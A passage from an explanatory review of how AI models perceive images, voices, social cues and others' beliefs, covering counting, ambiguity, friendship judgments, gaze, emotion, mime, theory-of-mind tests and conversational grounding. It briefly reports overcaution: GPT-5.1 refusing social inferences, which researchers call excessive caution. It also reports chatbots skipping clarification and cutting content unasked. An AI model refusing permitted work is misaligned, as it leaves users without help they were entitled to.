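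Blurred detail probably isn't the main problem, though. Choosing a better size for each picture raised the average score of four models on 29 tests by only 0.7 to 2.7 points. *ResVision* also describes an experiment in which the model failed even though the detail survived. The researchers placed 6 to 20 small shapes in a strip that covered ten tokens. The language model counted correctly at least 93% of the time with fewer than ten shapes, 27% of the time with exactly ten, and never with more than ten. But a simple classifier working from the same ten tokens got the number right every time.

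The researchers then tracked the model's attention as it counted. The attention moved forward roughly one token for each number, so it ran out of tokens before the model had counted every shape. In a strip of 12 tokens with 18 shapes, attention had reached the tenth token by the fifteenth count and stayed there. The model kept returning to the picture, but in steps too coarse for the task. If this holds beyond the one model family and the artificial shapes in the experiment, Zhang and colleagues are right that the problem lies in how the model looks at the picture, but "passive" is the wrong word to describe how it looks.

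Tools fix some errors but not others. When Guo and colleagues let four combinations of model and software inspect the images repeatedly and run code, total failures fell from 944 to 759, but failures in which a model misread two overlapping objects as lined up in depth only fell from 102 to 101. Guo and colleagues comment that zooming into a flat picture can't recover lost depth. But the people in the study judged depth from the same flat pictures, so the pictures must have contained usable depth cues.

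### How far to trust the scores

ActiveVision has only 85 puzzles, so its scores are imprecise. GPT-5.5 scored 10.6%, but its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 19%. Claude Fable 5 scored 3.5%, with a plausible range of about 1% to 10%. These ranges overlap, so the test can't reliably rank the two models. Results for single tasks are even less reliable because each task has only five examples. A model that could solve 45% of the puzzles of one kind would still fail all five about one time in twenty. The gap between the models and the people, however, is far too large to be due to chance.

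The human scores show that the puzzles are solvable and the answer keys are mostly right, but not how well people in general would do. Three volunteers are too few to represent the population, even though their scores were close together (94.1%, 96.5% and 97.6%). In Humanity's Sixth Sense, the reported figures work out to one human answer per question, so the 93.1% is a pooled score that doesn't show how much individuals differ.

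That score is also high partly because of how the questions were selected. Guo and colleagues kept a question only if three reviewers in turn approved it and agreed on its answer, which left 522 of 3,466 questions. This sensibly removes ambiguous questions, but it also removes those on which people disagree. The human score of 93.1% therefore means that people usually agree with each other about clear cases. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the agreed answer to a question about somebody's motives could still be wrong.

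The pictures in ActiveVision are another possible weakness. Zhang and colleagues drew each puzzle with a program, then had an image generator redraw it as a realistic scene, so that a plain graph became ropes on driftwood or cracks between stones. The generator could have made the official answer wrong by adding or removing a line. Human participants saw the same pictures and got nearly everything right, which suggests that this happened rarely. A more serious doubt is whether these scenes resemble anything users photograph. Zhang and colleagues argue that counting, tracing and comparing are the same operations in an X-ray or a wiring diagram, which is plausible, but ActiveVision doesn't test it.

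The choice of tasks also limits what the scores mean. Researchers looking for a weakness choose tasks they expect models to fail, so scores of 10% or 55% on such tests don't tell a user how often a chatbot will misread an ordinary photo. Neither Guo and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues describe discarding questions because models got them right, which would have made the problem worse. Tests of this kind can also become outdated quickly. ZeroBench was introduced in 2025 as an impossible test for the models of the time. By July 2026, according to Moonshot AI, Claude Fable 5 could solve 23% of it at least once in five attempts, or 46% with Python.

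Elorian, which built Humanity's Sixth Sense with Scale AI, has a commercial interest in competitors' models scoring badly on the test. Eight days after announcing it, Elorian released its own visual model, Glimpse. *Elorian’s first AI model wants to reason with images* (gen-ai.news, 2026) reports the company's claim that Glimpse beats GPT-6 Astra at reading scientific charts and captioning short videos. Still, the test's questions are public, so outsiders can look for bias themselves, and three grading models from competing companies agreed on more than 95% of the answers they checked.

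### Seeing something and ignoring it

A model can see a picture correctly and still give a wrong answer about it. Dai, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested five models in *Seeing Is Not Enough*. In one example, they showed the models photographs with several cars and asked what colour "the car" was. A model might list every car's colour and then, in the same reply, give one colour as the answer. They call this a process failure, because the model has the evidence but its decision doesn't reflect it.

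On 457 such ambiguous questions, the models gave a single answer between 95.8% and 100% of the time. Dai and colleagues wanted them either to list the possibilities or to ask which one the user meant. They then tried three changes:

- Telling the models to list the candidates before answering helped unevenly. Gemini 3.1 Pro responded correctly to 89% of the questions, but Mistral Small 3.2 to only 15%.
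- Marking the candidates on the picture made them easier to see, but hardly helped four of the five models.
- Marking them and telling the models to inspect the candidates, judge whether only one fitted and then decide raised all five to between 87% and 91%.

With the last set of instructions, the models still answered at least 99% of unambiguous questions correctly, so they had not simply started hedging on every question.

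The comparison between the second and third changes is good evidence that better sight alone would not have solved the problem. It is less clear that the models were making a mistake. Someone who asks "What colour is the car?" presumably has one car in mind, and a person might reasonably answer for the car in the foreground. The successful instructions also told the models, in effect, that asking for clarification was an acceptable response, so some of the improvement may come from knowing which answers the test would accept.

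A second experiment avoids this objection. Models had to identify the stage of an activity from a photograph, such as whether a tool had touched an object yet or whether the job was finished. For photographs of physical changes, accuracy was 86.1% with instructions matched to the distinction being tested and 29.4% without them. But the researchers used their own labels for each picture to choose the instructions, and that choice narrowed down the answer. A chatbot in ordinary use would have to work out for itself which distinction mattered.

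The models in this study were smaller or older than the leading ones of late 2026, but the basic finding fits the counting experiment in *ResVision*, where the number was present in the tokens but the language model didn't output it. Better cameras and encoders will not correct such errors.

### Vision in use

Two tests from November 2026 require models to use what they see as part of a larger task. *VIALS-AA* (2026), from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, has 161 questions about scientific images and lets models enlarge the image and run code. Each question was run three times, and a model got credit only if all three answers were right. Consistency matters because a laboratory could not rely on a reading that changes from one attempt to the next. Gemini 4 Carbon led with 64%, and GPT-6 Astra scored 63%. Kimi K3.1 Pro and GPT-6 Astra each solved about three-quarters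 of the questions at least once, but Kimi solved only 45% in all three runs.

One question is about a gel, an image in which proteins appear as spots at heights that depend on their weight. The model has to find spot 22 and estimate its weight, which is between 40 and 50 kilodaltons. GPT-6 Astra enlarged the image fourfold, looked at it once more and answered correctly. Claude Sonnet 5.5 measured the scale, drew reference lines and calculated about 48.7 kilodaltons, which is also correct. Grok 4.7 viewed the image 20 times and answered 50 to 70. It had apparently measured the position of the printed label "22" instead of the faint spot it pointed to, and each of its later checks started from that mistake.

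The other test, in Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), gives a model control of a simulated robot with 29 joints, two three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. The model practises each of ten tasks five times and may keep only the notes and code it has written. It then tries each task in ten new scenes with different rooms and lighting, and earns partial credit for partial success. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 71.0 out of 100 and completed 61 of its 100 attempts. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 57.5 and completed 43.

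In every navigation trial, every model walked the robot to its destination without moving a package, and most models played the full melody on a toy piano in most trials. The models did badly at household chores. In 90 attempts to load a dishwasher, they got a dish into the rack five times, and no attempt at the laundry ended with an item in the washing machine. These failures can't be attributed to vision alone, because the robot's fingers also have to grip a plate or a limp shirt. A model will drop a plate if it misjudges its distance by a few centimetres, or if it sees the plate perfectly but closes the hand too early.

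## Can models read people from how they look and sound?

A model's reading of a frowning man in a video is harder to check than its count of ten shapes, because the tester usually doesn't know what the man felt and has to rely on what other viewers think he felt. Girard, Zheng and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *FriendBench* by asking whether two people had met before the recording, which is a matter of fact.

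### Friends or strangers

Girard and colleagues took a 20-second clip of each of 96 pairs from a public collection of filmed conversations. Half the pairs knew each other, as friends, relatives, partners or colleagues, and the other half had just met. In every clip, the pair was playing the same ice-breaker, in which one person poses a choice, such as flight or invisibility, and the two discuss it.

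Because every pair plays the same game, the topic doesn't reveal whether they are friends or strangers. In free conversation, students who have just met tend to ask what the other is studying, while friends mention things they both know about. A model could spot this in a transcript without noticing how the two behave. When every pair is discussing superpowers, a judge has to rely on their manner, such as whether they laugh together or reply quickly. Girard and colleagues also balanced the two groups by recording site and by whether the pair were of the same gender, so neither could serve as a clue.

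An earlier test, *HumanSense* (Qin, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), asked how well two people in a video knew each other but did not hold the topic of conversation constant. Human judges answered 27 of 30 questions correctly, while the average viewer in *FriendBench* was right 61% of the time. The videos and questions differ in other ways too, but clues from the topic probably account for some of the gap.

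About 90 Americans judged the transcripts, about 90 others judged the sound recordings, and a third group judged the videos with sound. Each person judged 32 pairs, which gave 25 to 35 judgements per clip. The models received almost the same instructions. The 26 entries came from seven companies and covered 14 models in different set-ups, such as with and without reasoning. The table compares the best entry for each version with the average person and with the majority vote of everyone who judged a clip. Guessing would score 50%.

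| Version | Judge | Correct | Familiar pairs recognised | Strangers recognised | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Average person | 49.9% | 54.6% | 45.3% | 0.00 | −0.12 |
| Text | Human majority | 51.0% | 59.6% | 42.6% | 0.05 | −0.21 |
| Text | GPT-4o mini | 56.2% | 20.8% | 91.7% | 0.54 | 1.06 |
| Sound | Average person | 56.3% | 57.2% | 55.5% | 0.32 | −0.02 |
| Sound | Human majority | 63.5% | 64.6% | 62.5% | 0.68 | −0.03 |
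| Sound | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 66.7% | 39.6% | 93.8% | 1.21 | 0.86 |
| Video with sound | Average person | 60.9% | 58.7% | 63.2% | 0.56 | 0.06 |
| Video with sound | Human majority | 71.9% | 70.2% | 74.5% | 1.16 | 0.06 |
| Video with sound | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 66.7% | 41.7% | 91.7% | 1.12 | 0.77 |

Neither people nor models could tell much from the transcripts. The best of nine text entries scored 56.2%, while the best of nine people flipping coins would average about 57%. With sound, the best model scored slightly above the human majority, and with video slightly below it. None of the gaps between the best model and the majority is statistically reliable. These results don't show that the two are equally good, because five percentage points is only five clips, and a test this small could easily miss a real difference of ten points.

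A majority vote is also a demanding standard because it pools about 30 opinions. The best models beat the average individual by ten points on sound and six on video, but they were the best of 12 sound entries and five video entries. Only three of the 26 entries did reliably better than guessing, all of them versions of Google's Gemini. The selection of models was also uneven, since OpenAI's text entries, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, dated from 2024 and only Google and Meta had models in the video version.

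### A lean towards "stranger"

The best models reached their scores differently from people. With sound, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview recognised 19 of the 48 familiar pairs (the hits) and called 3 of the 48 stranger pairs familiar (the false alarms). The measure of discrimination, d′, needs both rates, and so does the measure of response bias:

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The conversion z gives no finite value for a rate of 0% or 100%, so Girard and colleagues added 0.5 to each count and 1 to each total:

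- The hit rate is 19.5/49 = 0.398, and z(0.398) = −0.259.
- The false-alarm rate is 3.5/49 = 0.071, and z(0.071) = −1.465.
- d′ = −0.259 − (−1.465) ≈ 1.21
- c = −½ × (−0.259 − 1.465) ≈ 0.86

If every clip gives the judge some impression of familiarity, and familiar pairs give a stronger impression on average, then d′ is the distance between the two groups' averages, in standard deviations. The judge says "familiar" whenever the impression passes a cut-off. An unbiased judge puts the cut-off halfway between the averages, and c is the distance of the judge's actual cut-off from that halfway point. Gemini's cut-off was 1.465 standard deviations above the average for strangers, while the average for familiar pairs was only 1.21 above it, so Gemini answered "familiar" only when two people seemed closer than a typical pair who knew each other. Of its 22 "familiar" answers, 19 were right, but it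 missed 29 of the familiar pairs.

The human majority erred almost equally in both directions. The majority's d′ on sound was only 0.68, so Gemini may have been better at telling the two groups apart, though 96 clips are too few to be sure. With its d′ unchanged and its cut-off at the halfway point, Gemini would have been right about 73% of the time instead of 67%.

Whether such a bias helps depends on how many of the pairs are strangers. If nine pairs in ten were strangers, Gemini would be right 88% of the time at these rates and the human majority 63%, although a program that always answered "stranger" would be right 90% of the time. If nine pairs in ten knew each other, as on a family video call, Gemini would be right 45% of the time and the human majority 64%.

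The bias towards answering "stranger" varies so much between models that Girard and colleagues doubt it comes from most people in the world being strangers to each other. When judging from sound, Gemini 3.5 Flash leaned towards "familiar" instead, and Voxtral called all 96 pairs familiar. The researchers used only one wording of the instructions, so a different wording might change the bias.

### Does seeing people help?

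Adding video to the audio raised the average person's accuracy by about 4.5 points, with a plausible range of 1.9 to 6.8. The majority vote improved from 63.5% to 71.9%, while the best model score stayed at 66.7%. Girard and colleagues conclude that current models pick up cues in people's voices but make too little use of visible behavior.

The evidence about people is much stronger than the evidence about models. The human estimate comes from thousands of judgements, whereas each model judged each clip once. For a model, the average human gain of 4.5 points would mean judging about four more clips correctly, too few to distinguish from chance. The two scores of 66.7% also belong to different models. Adding the picture lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's score from 66.7% to 57.3% and Meta's Muse Spark's from 57.3% to 54.2%, but it raised Gemini 3.5 Flash's from 63.5% to 66.7%, not far short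 of the average human gain.

The picture clearly influenced Gemini 3.5 Flash. From sound alone it recognised 81% of familiar pairs and 46% of strangers. With the picture it recognised 42% and 92%, so it went from favouring "familiar" to favouring "strangers". Its d′ rose from 0.76 to 1.12, which may be real improvement or luck. The other two models did not benefit from the picture, which fits their general weaknesses in vision, but *FriendBench* would have to be several times larger to show that the strongest models gain nothing from seeing people.

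Models may also see a social cue and not act on it. *Can Agents Read the Room?* (2026) tests this with simulated social scenes. In one, a man says he is fine but looks miserable, and a friend has to decide how to respond. Giving the seven models direct access to the images did not ensure that they used the visible cues in their decisions.

### Children and the people looking after them

Words matter less in conversations with very young children, who communicate largely by looking, pointing and reaching. *Before Words, Beyond Speech* (Huynh, Bravo-Sánchez and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test called NEST, built from 1,208 clips of children, most of them with a caregiver, in homes, classrooms and laboratories. Annotators labelled the clips, which last about 12 seconds, without sound, and the researchers turned the labels into multiple-choice questions at three levels.

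| Level | What the questions cover | People | Qwen3.5-27B | GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contextual | Age, place and main activity | 82.1% | 88.5% | 82.6% |
| Behavioural | Where people look and what they do at a given moment | 92.4% | 73.7% | 69.3% |
| Interpersonal | Whether, why and how one person responds to another | 86.5% | 65.8% | 68.4% |

The models matched or beat people on context, but the human score is misleadingly low. People identified the main activity 68% of the time, compared with 83% for Qwen. In one question, the options included "playing with toys", "sorting toys into a box" and "arranging stuffed animals in a line", which can all describe much the same scene. Some of the models' lead may come from choosing the expected wording.

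When asked which object two people were looking at, Qwen answered correctly 92% of the time, slightly more often than people did. When it had to say whether two people were looking at each other, at the same object or at neither, it scored 62%, while people scored 93%. In the first task, the model is told that both people are looking at something, so it only has to find a likely object. In the second, it has to work out where each person is looking. A small program built specially to track gaze scored 65%, so the problem is not limited to chatbots.

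One explanation is that models judge gaze mainly from the head, not the eyes, as Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2025) found in *Vision-Language Models Mistake Head Orientation for Gaze Direction*. They photographed people looking at objects, with the head pointed at the object, at a different object or in no set direction. Head direction would be enough for reading someone who turns to face a speaker, but not a child who glances sideways to check a parent's reaction. Zhang and colleagues blame the training data, because they trained another vision model of a similar design to do better.

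The models were also less accurate on short actions. Typical accuracy in identifying what someone was doing at a given time rose from about 44% for actions under one second to about 60% for actions of five seconds or more. Huynh and colleagues suspect that the models received too few frames of the short actions.

At the interpersonal level, models were better at explaining a reaction than at identifying the reaction an action had produced. Qwen scored 77% on causes and 58% on consequences. Huynh and colleagues suggest that a reaction narrows down its cause, whereas a child who is offered a toy might do many things. But the child's response is visible in the clip, and people did better on consequences (94%) than on causes (86%).

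The wording of the questions explains the difference better, because it made causes easier to guess than consequences. Without the video, Qwen still scored 60.5% on questions about causes and 42.3% on questions about consequences. Adding the video raised both scores by 16 points.

Models also had to describe the interaction in their own words. GPT-5 mini's descriptions covered 44% of the details in the annotators' descriptions, and Qwen's 22%. Qwen was often too general, writing for example that a child was interacting with an adult. The grading program was somewhat strict, but experts who checked a sample still credited Qwen with only about a quarter of the details.

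The comparison with people has limits. Five experts who knew the tasks provided the human answers, so parents or passers-by might do worse. The closed models were small, cheap versions, and the researchers limited frames to 512 pixels a side, which leaves few pixels for a child's eyes. Adding a speech transcript improved the models' scores by only about one point, but the annotators labeled silent video, so this doesn't show that sound is unimportant between children and caregivers.

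### Tone of voice and gesture

Sound matters more when the words don't convey the speaker's emotion. In *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025) used recordings of actors saying neutral sentences such as "It's eleven o'clock" in different emotional tones. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the intended emotion 34.9% of the time from the recording alone, compared with 12.5% for random guessing. Adding the transcript raised Gemini's score to 41.7% but lowered the open model Qwen2.5-Omni's from 34.0% to 19.8%. The transcript only repeated words already in the recording, so including the neutral sentence in writing probably made Qwen more likely to answer "neutral". Gemini scored only 15.7% on laughs, sighs and other sounds without words.

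A chatbot may take in the tone of a voice without using it in its answer, so these scores don't show that the emotional information failed to reach the models. In Gemma 4 12B, the earlier example, Harwath and colleagues found information about the speaker's emotion in the output of the first 12 layers.

Sarcasm is a harder case because the voice contradicts the words. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Hear What They Expect*, tested models on English sitcoms and Mandarin stand-up comedy. With sound added to the transcript, Qwen3-Omni, the larger of their two main models, caught seven or eight more sarcastic remarks per 100 English clips but also labeled about ten more sincere remarks sarcastic. The sound mostly made the model more likely to answer "sarcastic", a shift in response bias much like Gemini's between sound and video.

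The researchers traced the false alarms to high pitch and irregular pauses. They then altered only the pitch and pauses of sincere clips that the models had judged correctly. In the worst case, the models labeled 60% of the altered clips sarcastic. Gemini 3 Flash Preview was also susceptible to these changes. In the researchers' recordings, sarcastic English was lower in pitch than sincere English, but other studies of English have found the opposite, so pitch alone is a poor guide even for people. An excited or nervous user might well speak at a higher pitch and pause in odd places, and these models would be liable to mistake a sincere remark for sarcasm.

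*MimeQA* (Li, Tjandrasuwita and colleagues, 2025) tests understanding without speech, using 806 questions about mime performances on YouTube. People answered 86.0% correctly, Gemini 2.5 Pro 38.3% and GPT-4o 31.3%. Gemini scored 15.5% without the video, so it did get some information from the performances. It did worst at recognising imaginary objects and activities, scoring 28.4% against 89.8% for people. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones might do much better.

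### What counts as a right answer

*FriendBench* shows that an answer key based on viewers' agreement can be wrong. On more than a quarter of the pairs, most viewers were wrong or viewers were evenly split. Girard and colleagues estimate that only 22% of viewers would correctly recognise the two strangers in one clip as strangers. A majority vote would have labelled them friends, and a model that answered correctly would have been marked wrong.

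Questions about emotion or intention rarely have a recorded answer to check against. For *SIV-Bench*, Kong, Zu and colleagues (2025) collected 2,792 clips from TikTok and YouTube and asked models about the scene, people's feelings, intentions and relationships, and what might happen next. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 85% on the scene but 54% on feelings, intentions and relationships. Models often confused relationships that look alike, such as mistaking a boss and an employee for colleagues. On 200 questions that models got wrong most often, people scored 74.4%, Gemini 3 Pro 45.5% and GPT-5.1 39.0%.

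The way Kong and colleagues chose the questions favours people over models. They had three models answer a set of candidate questions and threw out those that all three got right. They then kept only the questions on which at least two people independently agreed with the answer. People also wrote further questions that were meant to be difficult. The final 200 questions were again selected for the models' errors, so the 29-point gap is a poor guide to how people and models compare on ordinary videos. Kong and colleagues also acknowledge that some clips allow several plausible readings.

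GPT-5.1 got some of its low marks because it often refused to infer social facts from people's appearance, which the researchers call excessive caution. The people in the study made such inferences readily and matched the answer key more often, but a user might prefer the cautious model to one that judged them by their clothes.

In *HumanSense*, people matched the label for a person's facial expression on 28 of 30 questions, but correctly judged whether a speaker was lying on only 16 of 30, about what guessing would give. The test scored answers about expressions against the label that came with the video, whatever the person actually felt, and answers about lying against whether the speaker had in fact lied. GPT-4o did badly on both, with 7 of 30 on expressions and 9 of 30 on lies. Thirty questions give only rough estimates, but the human scores suggest that people agree about how a face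 looks far more easily than they can tell what the person actually thinks or feels.

A face is weak evidence of a feeling. People smile out of politeness, keep a straight face when they are upset, and sometimes frown because the sun is in their eyes. Voices are similarly unreliable. The actors who said "It's eleven o'clock" in an angry voice were presumably not angry, so the right answer was the emotion they were trying to portray. A model could learn to recognise portrayals and still miss real anger, which is often quieter.

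Questions about mime are more likely to have a right answer because performers want the audience to understand them. *Can Vision Language Models Understand Mimed Actions?* (Cho, Lin and colleagues, 2025) points out that interpretations of nonverbal behaviour vary a lot between individuals and cultures, but that interpretations of mime vary much less. The large gap in *MimeQA* is therefore better evidence of a weakness than a similar gap on emotions would be. Li and colleagues removed questions to which a second person gave an inconsistent answer, but these were only 2.4% of the total.

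Because the labels are in doubt, a score on an emotion test doesn't prove how well a model detects feelings. A low score shows only that the model describes faces or voices differently from most viewers, not that it is worse than people at knowing what someone feels. A company couldn't use a high score to justify judging job applicants or pupils by their faces. As with Humanity's Sixth Sense, the high human scores mostly reflect agreement among people.

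Knowing what impression most people would form still helps a chatbot in conversation. If nearly everyone would hear a remark as a joke, a chatbot that takes it literally will respond badly. Tests based on agreement can reveal when a chatbot lacks this knowledge, as long as nobody treats the shared impression as a fact about the person. Viewers of the wedding speech would probably agree that the woman looks close to tears, and a chatbot that agreed with them could still be wrong about why. She is in the best position to say whether the cause is grief or nerves.

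## Can models work out what people believe and want in a conversation?

If a chatbot can't tell from the woman's face whether she is grieving or nervous, it can still reason from what she has said, or ask her. Such reasoning requires theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe, want or intend, and to use this to predict their behaviour. Researchers mostly test language models for this ability with short written stories, which have clearer right answers than videos of faces.

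### The false-belief test

Omar puts his keys in a drawer and goes out. While he is away, Lena moves them to a coat pocket. When Omar comes back for his keys, where will he look first?

He will look in the drawer, because he didn't see Lena move them. To answer correctly, the reader has to set aside the knowledge that the keys are in the pocket. Young children tend to name the object's real location, and usually learn to answer correctly between the ages of about four and six. Psychologists treat a correct answer as a sign of theory of mind because the child has to keep track of someone else's belief while knowing that it is false.

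A language model may have an easier way to get the answer, which would weaken this interpretation. Psychologists have published such stories since the 1980s, and a model could learn from them that the answer is usually the first hiding place, then give that answer without keeping track of what anyone saw.

In 2023 the psychologist Michal Kosinski suggested that theory of mind "may have spontaneously emerged" in language models. According to *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (2026), a GPT-3.5 model answered 93% of Kosinski's false-belief questions correctly, about as well as nine-year-olds. For the version published in 2024, a research assistant who didn't know the hypothesis wrote forty new tasks, so that models could not have memorised the answers. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) reports that GPT-4 solved about as many of these as six-year-olds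 do.

Another psychologist, Tomer Ullman, soon showed that small changes to the tests could make a model fail. In one classic story, somebody finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and, without looking inside, believes the label. Ullman made the bag transparent, so the person could see the popcorn. GPT-3.5 passed the original version but often answered the new one as if the person were still mistaken. Natalie Shapira and colleagues also argued in 2023 that models relied on shallow shortcuts. *FANToM* (2023) cites their finding that models did worse than people on a range of tests. *ToMBench* (2024) describes the suspected shortcuts as spurious correlations, in which a model picks up on features that usually accompany the right answer.

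Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024) made a much broader comparison, involving 1,907 people, in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*. GPT-4 matched people on false beliefs and did better on irony, hints and stories about complex motives such as misdirection. It did worse only at recognising a faux pas, a remark that offends because the speaker doesn't know something. Meta's LLaMA2-70B, the weakest model on most of the other tests, did better than people on this one and made no errors in 14 of its 15 runs.

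In one story, Jill has just put up new curtains, and her friend Lisa calls them horrible. When the researchers asked whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, the expected answer was no, but GPT-4 usually replied that the story didn't include that information, which is strictly true. When they asked instead whether Lisa was more likely to have known or not, GPT-4 gave the expected answer every time, so it could make the inference but hadn't committed to it when asked the first question.

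LLaMA2's success largely reflected response bias, like the lean towards "stranger" in *FriendBench*. The expected answer was always that the speaker didn't know, so a model that always assumed ignorance would get a perfect score. Strachan and colleagues therefore wrote versions in which the remark implied that the speaker did know, and neutral versions that gave no hint. People and GPT-4 changed their answers accordingly, but LLaMA2 answered these two versions in much the same way.

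The false-belief stories had a similar weakness. In the control stories, the second character moves a different object, so the right answer is still the first hiding place. A model that always named the first place would have passed both kinds of story. Ullman's changes are useful because they make that answer wrong.

But when Strachan and colleagues gave such altered stories to GPT models and 757 people, the models did badly, as Ullman had found, and people also failed on half of the alterations. Failing a transparent-bag story is therefore weak evidence of lacking theory of mind, since people may also read a familiar kind of story carelessly. In *Do large language models have a theory of mind?* (2025), Pang, Pang and colleagues recommend ruling out simpler explanations, such as learned associations, one at a time, as researchers do with animals.

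### Harder tests and newer models

Newer models have largely mastered the basic false-belief test. In a study published in *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), models estimated how likely a character was to look for an object in each of several containers. Adults who know where the object really is tend to overestimate the chance that the character will look there, a mistake known as the curse of knowledge. GPT-5 gave a probability of about 100% to the container that matched the character's belief and about 0% to the true location. This may be easier for a model than for a person. Strachan and colleagues suggest that people find false beliefs hard because they have to suppress their own view of the situation, which a model may not have.

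Models also do well on nested beliefs, such as "I think that you believe that she knows". *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks* (Street, Siy and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-4 matched adults overall and did better than them on statements with six levels.

Results vary more on other tests. On *ToMBench*, which covers eight kinds of task, GPT-4 scored about ten points below humans, who scored 85.4%. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a harder test on which GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B did only slightly better than chance. On *OmniToM* (2026), which tests whether models can spell out the beliefs in a story, GPT-5's scores ranged from 73 to 96 depending on the kind of story and the aspect of the belief.

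The most informative of the recent tests requires models to create beliefs in other people instead of reporting them. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026) gave six models a simulated building in which they could move people and objects but not talk to anyone. A typical goal is to make Liam believe that Ava is in the break room when she isn't. One solution is to bring both of them into the break room, send Liam out, and then move Ava somewhere else. More complex goals combine up to three such beliefs, or involve what one person believes about another's belief.

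GPT-5 achieved about 80% of the 600 goals and was the only model to do better than people. On the goals that involved false beliefs, people scored between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. The comparison is only approximate, because the 40 participants had first passed two simple tasks of the same kind, and they dragged figures around a screen while the models worked from text. People's results also varied less between settings, such as a hospital and a wedding reception. The setting wouldn't matter to a model that reasoned only about who had seen what, so GPT-5's success probably still depends partly on familiar details.

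### Predicting a partner and acting on the prediction

Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, call the ability to predict others "literal" theory of mind and the ability to adapt to them "functional" theory of mind. Someone who correctly predicts that a colleague will be late, but doesn't bring a book to read while waiting, shows only the first. They argue that most tests for language models are "broken" because they measure only prediction. Testers can assume that a person who predicts well will also use the prediction, but models often act in ways that don't match their answers.

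Their main example is rock, paper, scissors against a partner who makes the same move 100 times in a row. A win earns 1 point, a draw 0 and a loss −1. They measure how well a player adapts by its regret, the points it loses compared with the best possible play:

Δ = Σₜ (r*ₜ − rₜ)

Here rₜ is the player's score in round t and r*ₜ is the score of the best reply. If the partner always plays rock, the best reply is paper, which earns 1 point a round. A player who chooses at random averages 0 points, so its regret is 1.00 a round. The researchers also calculated the regret each model would have had by always playing the best reply to its own prediction.

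| Player | Correct predictions | Regret per round if it had used its predictions | Actual regret per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple learning program | 97.4% | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| LLaMA-2 70B Chat | 92.1% | 0.12 | 0.86 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 96.7% | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (small version) | 63.7% | 0.54 | 0.07 |

A model's accuracy at predicting its partner's moves was a poor guide to how well it played. LLaMA-2 predicted the moves correctly 92% of the time but played little better than at random. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason step by step, played almost perfectly even though its stated predictions were often wrong.

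This supports the claim that prediction and action need separate tests, but it is weaker evidence about understanding other people. When Riemer and colleagues told a newer model, LLaMA-3 70B, exactly what the partner would play next, its regret was still 0.24 a round, three times that of the simple program. If a player knows that rock is coming and doesn't choose paper, the mistake doesn't come from misunderstanding the partner. The researchers suspect that these models struggle to reason over a long record of past rounds.

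Game theorists might defend choosing evenly among the three moves because no opponent can exploit it. Riemer and colleagues reply that this is sensible against a perfect opponent but wasteful against the imperfect people a chatbot meets. They accept that prediction is enough for some uses in which the model only gives advice and a person makes the decision, but point out that users would often want a recommendation as well. A developer could also fix the problem through training in a game this simple, but chatbot companies generally don't retrain a model for each user, so the model has to adapt within the conversation.

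Slater and colleagues gave newer models a question-and-answer version of each false-belief goal. Claude Sonnet 4.5's odds of success were about eight times as high when it answered questions as when it had to act. GPT-5 showed no clear difference, so language models don't necessarily have this gap. However, the people in the simulated building do nothing unless the model moves them, whereas a real partner reacts. DeepSeek-R1's near-perfect play got much worse against a partner whose moves depended on DeepSeek-R1's. Its regret rose to 0.91 a round, compared with 0.22 for the simple program.

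### Checking understanding

People in a conversation can ask questions instead of having to infer everything. They build common ground, the knowledge they know they share, by checking as they go. A listener may ask a clarifying question ("Do you mean the second verse?"), acknowledge what the speaker said ("I see") or ask a follow-up question that takes the topic further. If a misunderstanding still occurs, someone has to repair it ("No, I meant the other one").

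Suppose the woman with the wedding speech types, "Can you fix the part about my dad?" A friend would probably ask what was wrong with it. A chatbot may instead guess that the passage is too long and cut half of it. She explains that she can't get through it without crying. The chatbot apologises and breaks the shortened passage into easier sentences, but the half it cut contained the story she most wanted to tell. She now has to notice this and ask for the story back. Asking her at the start what was wrong would have avoided both mistakes.

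*Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues, 2023) measured how often models skip such questions. The researchers took real conversations in which one person was teaching, comforting or persuading another. At each of that person's turns, they gave GPT-3.5 the conversation so far and had it write the next message. Its messages were 77.5% less likely than the human ones to contain a clarifying question, follow-up question or acknowledgement. (The researchers call these "grounding acts", a different use of the word from Harnad's.) In the emotional support conversations, people asked follow-up questions in 28% of their messages and GPT-3.5 in 11%. People asked clarifying questions in 3%, and GPT-3.5 never did. In one English lesson, a student says she is the leader of her class, like a president or mayor. The teacher asks whether she means a head girl, but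 GPT-3.5 congratulates her on the responsibility.

Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, found the same imbalance in records of real chatbot use. Users clarified something in 6% of their messages and chatbots in 2%. Chatbots provided more than the user had asked for in 45% of their messages. Users had to repair a misunderstanding in 18% of their messages, compared with 3% in a collection where a person played the assistant, though the comparison is rough because those conversations were about different tasks. Users were also more likely to correct or rephrase something if they had just done so. In one set of records, they did this in 12% of first messages, but in 30% of messages that came right after another correction or rephrasing.

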